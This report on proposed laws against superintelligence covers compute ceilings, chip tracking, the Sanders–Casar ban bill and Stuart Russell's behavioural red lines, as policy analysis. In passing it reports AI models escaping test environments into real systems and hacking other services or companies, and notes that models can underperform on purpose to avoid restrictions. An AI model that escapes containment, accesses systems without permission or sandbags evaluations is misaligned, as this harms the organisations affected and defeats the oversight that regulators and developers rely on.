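A law must define superintelligence more precisely than a statement does. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in 2026 does this by listing forbidden traits. The older approach is a compute ceiling, which bans training any model with more than a set number of operations.

Compute ceilings are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one simple arithmetic calculation. An inspector can estimate a training run's total before it begins by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the run will achieve, and the run's length in seconds. The inspector doesn't need to know what the model will be able to do or whether it will be safe.

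Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before training it. Their treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no court could safely test. So anyone who exceeds the treaty's compute limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to build superintelligence, and evidence that the model is harmless would not be a defence.

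The drawback of compute ceilings is that compute measures danger only indirectly. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. A large model trained only to forecast the weather could exceed the ceiling, while a smaller one that was good at designing viruses could stay under it.

A compute ceiling must carefully define which operations count. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defined an operation as a sum on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company's lawyers could argue that most of a modern run does not count. Scher and colleagues closed this gap by counting all operations in any format or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

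### Three proposals and one training run

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, of the campaign group Control AI, proposed three tiers of rules based on computation before the first international AI summit in 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) set a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ operations, above which only a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a secure laboratory under international control, could develop AI. Between that and a lower "danger threshold", a company could go ahead if it convinced regulators that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Projects below the danger threshold would be exempt from these rules. The paper gives no figure for the danger threshold, but the treaty Miotti wrote to accompany it would start regulation at 10²¹ operations.

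The middle tier requires developers to show that a model is safe, which a ceiling is supposed to make unnecessary. Miotti and Wasil suggest that a company might show that its model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. They then concede that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. If regulators enforced the requirement strictly, the real ceiling would therefore be the danger threshold of 10²¹ operations. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform that many in about 18 hours. Under Miotti's treaty, developers would only have to show that they are following appropriate safeguards, such as outside audits. Companies could do that today, but it would be much weaker evidence of safety.

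Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ operations. At the time, nobody had trained a model with that much computation. He also proposed limiting running speed to 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the full output of 100,000 H100 chips working as one system. Developers would report anything above 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ per second.

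The speed limit restricts the computing that models do after training, which a ceiling on training alone misses. Aguirre's 10²⁷ ceiling covers all the computing behind an answer, including that of any larger model that generated training data for a smaller one. Otherwise a company could train a small model to imitate a large one and declare only the small one's compute.

Aguirre intends these limits as a backstop against superintelligence and does not expect them to prevent general AI. He accepts that a compute limit is unlikely to stop a dangerously powerful general AI unless the limit is quite low. For such systems he relies on licensing and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if nobody can prove they were careless.

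MIRI's draft is the most restrictive of the three. It bans training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, or more than 10²³ for further training of an existing model. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ must hand over the code and give inspectors access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² need no permission.

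The treaty also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose this number to fit the training limits. At half their maximum speed, using 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore exceed the first limit, but would find it impractical to reach the second.

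Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 H100s under the same assumptions. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the cluster performs 10¹⁹ a second. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Proposal | Lower threshold | Time to reach it | Ceiling | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, with Miotti's treaty | 10²¹ | Under 2 minutes | 10²⁴ | 28 hours |
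| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 17 minutes | 10²⁴ | 28 hours |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 12 days | 10²⁷ | 3.2 years |

The company could register the run and finish it under Aguirre's ceiling, but it would break the law on the second day under either of the other ceilings.

The gap reflects different aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop general AI from advancing at all. They argue that nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, and that setting the ceiling too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. Aguirre wants to leave room for an AI industry below the ceiling.

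Miotti has since moved towards Aguirre's number. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and colleagues, has a ceiling of 10²⁷, according to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Miotti's treaty had said that the thresholds would need to come down over time. His ceiling may have gone up because many popular models had passed 10²⁴ by 2025, and politicians would find it hard to outlaw products that their voters use.

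### Better algorithms

A fixed ceiling gets weaker every year because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over six years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would reach the capability that takes 10²⁷ today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

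Miotti's answer is to review the thresholds at least once a year, and Aguirre would let an international agency lower his. This works for a while, but to keep capability constant for five years, the MIRI ceiling would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in three days, and nobody would be monitoring them under the treaty.

Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that advances general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would look for unfamiliar techniques in approved training runs.

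They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and say they are not excited about it. But given their premises, their reasoning is sound, since a limit on hardware alone only delays superintelligence. However, a ban on research brings back the vagueness that the ceiling had removed. An inspector can count operations, but has to use judgement to decide whether a paper on more efficient training "materially" advances superintelligence.

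Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more invasive. By September 2026, Amodei reported, AI was already helping to build its successors. MIRI's draft treaty mainly restricts training, so it now covers less of the danger than it did when it was written.

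### Hidden chips and reluctant states

One country cannot enforce a ceiling for long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years. They expect the United States and China could together bring in or restrain almost everyone else, starting with trade controls and sanctions. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

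Very few companies can make AI chips, which gives governments one big advantage. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

Finding chips that people already own is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They think researchers could trace much of the rest with further work, leaving roughly a million untraced.

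Size determines whether inspectors can find a hidden cluster. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

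By these figures, a low ceiling would be hard to enforce. Under the assumptions above, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, and 100 would do it in about four months. Reaching 10²⁷ in four months would take 100,000 chips, which are very hard to hide. A ceiling of 10²⁴ leaves a wider margin for better algorithms, but cheats could break it with hardware that fits in a shipping container. Inspectors could enforce a ceiling of 10²⁷ much more reliably, but it would allow models trained with a thousand times more compute.

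Scher and colleagues reply that satellites are only one tool. Police and regulators can require owners to declare their chips, check sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. This reply is persuasive when a government is trying to find a company's chips, but much less so when the government itself is hiding them. In that case, the treaty relies on foreign intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than outside researchers can.

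Aguirre would put much of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received a coded permission. It could also prove roughly where it was by answering a signal, since nothing travels faster than light and a quick reply means the chip is nearby. He believes existing chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are more doubtful. They expect that security features able to resist a determined government would take two to five years to develop, and they note that an owner could refuse to install the update. Until somebody settles this question, a treaty between rivals would probably need human inspectors in the data centres.

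### Useful systems and the comparison with medicine

Miotti and Wasil argued in 2023 that a ceiling of 10²⁴ would hardly affect ordinary users, because most practical AI, such as cancer detection, needs far less compute. That was reasonable for specialised software, but by the middle of 2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴, including many of the general-purpose assistants that people use every day. Miotti's treaty would ban developing, possessing or using models above the ceiling, which would make those assistants illegal.

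MIRI's treaty avoids this by letting people keep using existing models. It also allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would still lose the benefits of better general models, possibly for decades, but they think this is worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of extinction.

Ball thinks the losses would be much larger than advocates admit. In the debate he described an AI that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, sped up many sciences, and surpassed every human at law and programming. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous, but any legal definition of superintelligence would probably include it. In practice, he said, legislators would pick some future version of GPT that sounded frightening and ban it.

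Although Tegmark organised a statement that calls for a prohibition, he replied that a good law need not define superintelligence. He said it should list the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show independent experts that their systems will not cause them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines this way. Requirements would be light for harmless products such as translation software and heavy for the most powerful systems. He expected that nobody could yet show that superintelligence would meet this standard, and was content to wait 20 years.

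Tegmark used thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, to show why companies should have to prove their products are safe. Regulators could not have banned that harm by name, since nobody had foreseen it. Tegmark wrongly said that the drug had injured more than 100,000 American babies. The real history supports his argument better. Thalidomide injured about 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety.

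Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now defending a licensing system rather than a ban. He doubted the comparison with other industries, because their regulators ask for specific statements that engineers can check. Aviation authorities, for example, ask whether the turbine blades meet a technical standard rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that an aircraft will never crash. Nobody has equivalent standards for a general AI, and Ball thought people would develop good ones only through experience, over a decade or more.

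Ball also worried that threatened industries and professions would press a licensing agency to block models that might eliminate jobs, since general AI affects almost every trade. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and proposed starting with one narrow requirement, a quantitative argument that a system will not overthrow the government. Ball had said he would not be particularly concerned by a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he would not support it. He did not believe that politicians would keep the law so narrow.

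Ball would prefer to let companies release products and face lawsuits for any damage. He conceded that this fails for the largest harms, since a pandemic that cost $100 trillion would bankrupt any AI company long before it had fully compensated the victims. Tegmark replied that some mistakes are too big to learn from, which is why nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb and pay for the damage later. Tegmark had the better argument on this point. Ball's main defence was that such a catastrophe is very unlikely and that a responsible company would not release a model that seemed capable of causing one. But the makers of thalidomide did not know what their drug would do, and AI developers cannot reliably test a model for behaviour that could cause a catastrophe.

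Ball and Tegmark disagree mostly because they estimate the danger differently, and they would still disagree about a ban if superintelligence were perfectly defined. Ball put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction at about 0.01%, a figure he later described as made up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if governments impose no safety requirements. Suppose each figure were the chance that approving superintelligence ends in disaster, and that approval requires more expected benefit than harm. Ball should then approve unless the harm is about 10,000 times the benefit, and Tegmark should refuse unless the benefit is at least nine times the harm.

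They also assign the burden of proof differently. Tegmark wants developers to show that their systems are safe, while Ball wants advocates of a new regulatory system to show that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, and says they have not yet done so. In 2024 Ball did not think that larger models would soon help people make biological weapons. He changed his mind after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and came to support a targeted state law on catastrophic risks. He wants a similarly concrete account of how extinction would happen. Tegmark objects that the first convincing evidence of the danger from superintelligence might be the catastrophe itself.

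## A ban by listed traits: the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas) introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September 2026. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The signatories of the 2025 statement could leave the term fairly loosely defined, but a law that carries prison sentences has to specify which systems are illegal. Sanders and Casar tried to specify them by listing abilities that could lead to superintelligence and banning any system that has even one.

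### What the bill would prohibit

The bill contains a pause, two bans and a system of federal approval. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the permanent ban on superintelligence covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

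A separate ban covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, as Del Schlangen explained in *Reason* in November 2026. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays one of them, even for internal use. The list includes the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

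The pause would start immediately and apply to advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. Aguirre would only require developers to report a training run of that size. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

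| Rule | What it applies to | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Superintelligence | Only a new act of Congress |
| Ban on precursors | Any system with one of the six traits | Presumably, removing the trait |
| Pause | Systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | A staffed department with clear rules |
| Federal approval | Advanced AI, after the pause | A charter for the company and approval of the system |

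The burden of proof differs from rule to rule. An inspector can settle whether the pause applies by counting operations. After the pause, a company would probably have to satisfy the department that its system met the rules, and would lose if the evidence was unclear. The bill leaves the standard of proof open, because the department and a board of scientific advisers would write the rules. To convict someone of building superintelligence or a system with a forbidden trait, prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, as in any American criminal trial. They would have to show that the system had the forbidden ability and that the defendant had acted recklessly or intentionally, but not that the system was unsafe.

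The pause would end when officials had finished their work, whether or not anyone had learned to build advanced AI safely. A president could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, or shorten it by appointing people to write weak rules quickly. Donald Trump would probably prefer weak rules. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations that week that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

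People who broke or tried to evade the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that cancels its charter and forces it to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. It could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

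### How the definition changed in three weeks

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September and narrowed its definition of superintelligence before introducing it. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" those of people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their 23 September press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

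On 3 September OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as general AI. Because the original definition included the word "match", it could have covered a product that went on sale the same day. Under the later definition, OpenAI could argue that Astra matches people without surpassing them.

The earlier summary also covered systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level, a phrase missing from the later press release. The phrase would have prevented a company from evading the ban by keeping a model just below that level with a restriction that anyone could remove. But it would have been hard to apply, since nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do with better tools or a little more training.

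Even the narrower definition covers much more than the 2025 statement, whose signatories meant AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The bill's definition refers to human performance without specifying which humans. A hypothetical model that beats the average adult at 70 tasks out of 100 and the best specialist at 30 would count as superintelligent if compared with the average adult, but would be legal if compared with specialists. A court would also have to choose the 100 tasks. If the comparison is with the average adult, the most capable current models may already be superintelligent, and the useful AI that Dean Ball expects by 2030 very likely would be.

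### A permanent ban on something that might become safe

The bill sets no condition for lifting its ban on superintelligence. Because it defines superintelligence by what a system can do, a company with a proven safe design would still be breaking the law. Congress could later repeal the ban, but the bill doesn't specify what evidence would justify repeal.

The sponsors' explanations support a more limited ban. In an interview published by WYSO, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar described superintelligent AI as smarter than humans, impossible for them to control and able to defy commands to turn off. By that description, a system that people could control would not be superintelligence. When Sanders announced the bill, he likewise said that he wanted to ban systems that humanity "cannot fully control" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office,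 *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill for similar reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". These are good reasons to wait until the odds of a good outcome improve, but not to outlaw a superintelligence that is safe.

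A supporter could defend the permanent wording by arguing that companies would lobby hard over any release condition, and that many of the scientists best qualified to judge whether it had been met work for those companies. Requiring a new act of Congress leaves the decision with elected politicians. But a company has little commercial reason to look for a safe design for a product it could never sell. Carmakers in the 1970s, by contrast, developed catalytic converters because they could sell cars that met the emissions standard.

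### Why advocates ban precursors

Some campaigners define the AI they want to ban as whatever could lead to human extinction. In September 2025 a lawyer criticised this approach on the forum LessWrong, in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. If a law defines the forbidden system by the catastrophe it causes, a court can act before the catastrophe only if someone proves that the system is going to cause extinction. Nobody can currently prove that about any system, so in practice a court could apply the law only after the catastrophe, when nobody may be left to enforce it.

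Other laws already act before any harm occurs. European regulators can fine a company for protecting personal data badly even if nobody has stolen any. Under American export controls, a company that supplies restricted software without a licence commits an offence whatever it intended. The lawyer's main model is nuclear arms control, which sets limits that inspectors can measure, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Some of these figures are guidelines for inspectors and exporters rather than treaty bans, but they are examples of precise thresholds.

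For AI, the lawyer suggested illustrative thresholds for abilities such as copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale and deceiving people systematically. The bill's six traits are the same kind of precursor, and a prosecutor could act on them before anyone was hurt. But they are much less precise than a weight of plutonium, because there is no agreed unit for measuring deception and "greatly accelerate" has no numerical threshold.

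Another forum user, TsviBT, had asked whether vague definitions are a problem, since ordinary law is full of them. Whether a killing is murder, for example, can depend on what the killer intended. A law could similarly forbid trying to build general AI. Some people would evade it, but many researchers would avoid work that was illegal and unpublishable.

The lawyer replied that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but may not survive a mistake about general AI. The lawyer added that companies would go to the edge of a vague rule, as multinationals do with tax law, and that a ban they avoided 80% of the time would be useless. This is a good reply where large companies are concerned, because they could easily get around a test of intent by saying they were building a tool for scientists.

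### Whether current models already have the traits

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies are building today, and cites the sponsors' September press release as evidence. In it, Sanders and Casar wrote that AI models can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of forbidden traits, and any one of those traits makes a system illegal. They also wrote that models can create "never-before-seen viruses", which is close to the trait concerning weapons, although a new virus is not necessarily a weapon.

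The sponsors were right about hacking. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's models also accessed four other online services during the July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models got out of test environments run by other organisations and into the real systems of three further organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. Any of the three companies would find it hard to argue in court that its best models lacked this trait.

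It is less clear whether current models meet the research trait. Schlangen thinks the word "automate" alone brings them under the ban, so a court would not need to decide what counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But that depends on how much of the research a system must do to count as automating it. The *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 describes AI agents that write code and carry out experiments while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A court could reasonably decide that no model can yet automate the whole process.

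Prosecutors would then have to rely on "greatly accelerate", for which the evidence is fairly strong. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. By that estimate, AI alone raised the pace by more than 50%, since doubling is a 100% increase. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

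Schlangen's conclusion therefore seems right for the most capable models, even if the word "automate" turns out to be the wrong basis for it. The sponsors would probably accept part of it. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" the capacity of AI to develop new AI in place of humans, so stopping some current work is one of the bill's purposes.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Tom's Guide also said that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The bill would probably spare small models and specialised medical software. The best general assistants would be at much greater risk of a ban, because the ban on precursors applies to possessing and deploying a system as well as developing one. The trait of deceiving humans could cover even more systems, since almost any chatbot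 can write a convincing lie, though a court might limit it to systems that deceive the people in charge of them.

Removing a listed trait could make a system legal again, and the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer might reduce a model's knowledge of weapons by leaving the relevant texts out of its training data. The ability to speed up AI research would be much harder to remove, because it consists largely of skill at programming and running experiments, which many customers pay for. Removing that skill would also deprive safety researchers of the model's help.

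A list of traits also gives developers a reason not to test for them, because thorough testing may produce evidence that could be used to convict them. Models can also score lower on purpose when a high score would lead to restrictions.

### Prison for reckless violations

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The penalties would cover certain decision-makers at companies, and individuals who work for no company. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. Since nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, an executive who approves a large training run will usually know that it might produce a forbidden trait. A jury would have little to guide it in deciding whether that risk was substantial and unjustifiable.

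Requiring intent would be worse, because no company sets out to build a system that deceives its users, so prosecutors could convict almost nobody. A recklessness standard also gives companies a reason to test their models, since an executive who has been warned about a trait and refuses to check for it looks reckless. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* goes further and calls for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, and for penalties severe enough that companies could not treat them as a cost of doing business.

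However, the lawyer's argument for strict liability depended on precise thresholds. The bill uses phrases like "greatly accelerate" to define crimes that carry 20-year sentences, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. Congress could fix much of this vagueness by requiring the department to publish a test for each trait and by protecting companies whose systems honestly passed the tests.

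### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

In early November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even win Republican support. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But Schlangen found that the act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

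AI companies disagree about what counts as AI self-improvement. Some include any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others include only improvements that AI makes fully autonomously, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). A ban based on the broader definition would make it illegal to write training code with an AI assistant. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that developers have done this for years.

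A ban based on the strict definition would allow everything companies do today. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, where "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, but people still supervise it. A company could obey the law by keeping one employee to approve each step, even if that employee no longer understood the work.

The main reason to single out recursive self-improvement is speed. AISI warns that capabilities could grow faster than anyone can measure them, assess the risks and develop safeguards, though it adds that progress could also slow down. A ban that took effect only when no humans were needed would be too late to prevent most of the acceleration.

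Congress could draw a line in between, for example by limiting the share of research that AI may lead. Anthropic published its 26% figure voluntarily and encouraged its competitors to release similar ones, but companies would have good reason to calculate the number differently if a law attached penalties to it. Amodei has instead proposed a waiting period before a developer may use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

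Despite these problems, the narrower ban has an advantage over a ban based on the six traits. It would restrict what companies do in their own laboratories, so the public could keep using existing models for medicine, law or programming. It would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, which ceilings on compute do not do.

### Prospects in Congress

The bill would bind only the United States, though it would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He argues that Chinese developers currently train their models on American ones, so strong American rules would slow them down too. This is plausible, but a Chinese company that had caught up by copying could continue with its own research.

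Casar has cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% opposed it. Support is less certain among organisations that worry about AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

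From the start, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and in early November it was still in committee. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

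## Licensing with the burden of proof on the developer: Stuart Russell's proposal

The Sanders and Casar bill would require federal approval for advanced AI but let officials decide what a company must show to get it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposes a more specific standard. Developers would have to prove, before release, that their systems will not do certain plainly unacceptable things.

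Russell explained the principle in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). He named nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches as products that governments regulate with reasonable success. In each case the provider must show that the product meets stated safety criteria before selling it, and "if that's not possible, so be it," he wrote.

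He still held this view in September 2026, when he discussed Amodei's call for a slowdown in the NDTV interview *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He said that merely slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "a barrier across the track" that a company could pass only by demonstrating that its system was safe, and he thought Amodei was really asking for the same thing.

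Russell also admitted in his testimony that nobody could write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, or identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. He said there was also no template for a safe AI that a law could require, as there is for standard nuclear plants. He therefore needed a rule that would work without such a criterion or template.

Sanders and Casar's bill lists prohibited abilities, so a model that can hack into computers would be illegal even if it never did so. Russell lists prohibited actions instead, so the same model could get a licence if its developer proved that it would never break into a computer without permission.

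### Making AI safe or making safe AI

Russell thinks most companies work in the wrong order. His essay *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, which the blog post *Red Lines* (2025) reproduces with comments, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the vision is to make AGI and then figure out how to make it safe. Russell calls this "precisely backwards".

Companies train a model whose workings they do not understand and then try to correct its behaviour. In the usual method, people rank the model's possible answers, and further training makes the model favour the kind they prefer. This makes bad answers rarer, but no one can say with high confidence that the model will never give one. For example, ChatGPT's training was supposed to stop it from reproducing its training data, but users got it to do so by asking it to repeat the word "poem" many times.

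In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) compared this work to making an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. He would rather build AI from parts that engineers understand, so that they can analyse the whole as they analyse an aircraft. One candidate is a system that only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical argument. It could be very useful, but it could state only what follows from the information people gave it, so it could not lie to them. Another is an assistant built to treat what people want as uncertain, so that it defers to them and lets them switch it off. Such assistants had begun to work in Minecraft, but Russell said they were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

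In the same talk he told a parable about an aviation industry that breeds giant birds instead of building aeroplanes. When the birds are large enough to carry passengers, the breeders ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a certificate. The FAA refuses because the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean during tests. The breeders then lobby Congress to remove the rules, and the public suffers. Russell's point is that an industry can choose the wrong technology and then try to change the rules to suit it.

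The parable is persuasive about who is at fault, but it is easy to refuse the birds a certificate when the audience knows that aeroplanes work. No safe design for general AI is known yet, so refusing to license unsafe ones would leave everyone without general AI until someone develops a safe one. That may still be the right decision, but it means giving up much more than the parable suggests.

### How behavioural red lines work

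Russell accepts that "safe" is too vague a word for a licensing rule. He told Handelsblatt (2026) that safety is fairly easy to define for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless somebody wants it to. General AI has countless uses, so it can do harm in countless ways. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, his statement to a Senate forum in December 2023, Russell (2023) therefore proposed a narrower requirement that developers at least prove that their systems will not cross certain "red lines".

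The legislature or regulator first names the forbidden conduct. Russell's examples include self-replication, breaking into other computers, advising terrorists on biological weapons, revealing classified information and defaming real people. These behavioural red lines put the duty on the developer, whereas rules about how people *use* AI normally punish the user afterwards. The red lines apply even when the forbidden act would help with a legitimate request. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which Russell wrote with eight colleagues, gives the example of an AI agent that spies through webcams to complete a task.

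Next, the regulator defines the act precisely enough for people to check. It might define self-replication as a system copying its weights (the numbers that training produces) to a machine its operator has not authorised. An engineer can tell whether that has happened, and software may be able to detect it. A precise definition also gives the developer something to prove and lets the regulator look for a counterexample.

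The developer then has to make its case. For example, it might argue that its model's weights fill two terabytes and the data centre's only outside connection carries one megabyte a second, so copying the weights out would take about 23 days, and the developer inspects the traffic every hour. The regulator can question each assumption, including whether the model could compress its weights or raise the connection's speed limit. If the argument fails, the developer gets no licence.

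Russell also wants safeguards after release, in case the proof was wrong. Each system would carry an off switch and a detector that nobody could remove. If a system did something prohibited, the regulator would take it off the market and could fine the developer. *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he suggested a fine of 10% of annual revenue.

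Under this procedure, the regulator has to recognise an unacceptable act and judge the developer's argument, but doesn't have to describe a safe AI. The developer chooses the design, much as Congress let carmakers choose their own emission controls. In the two-terabyte example, nobody has to understand the model, but the argument works only if the model stays in the building. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them. Russell would require every public copy to register itself and contain shutdown code, but a skilled user could probably delete the code. He has also suggested computer chips that refuse to run any program without a proof of safety, which would mean replacing much of the world's hardware.

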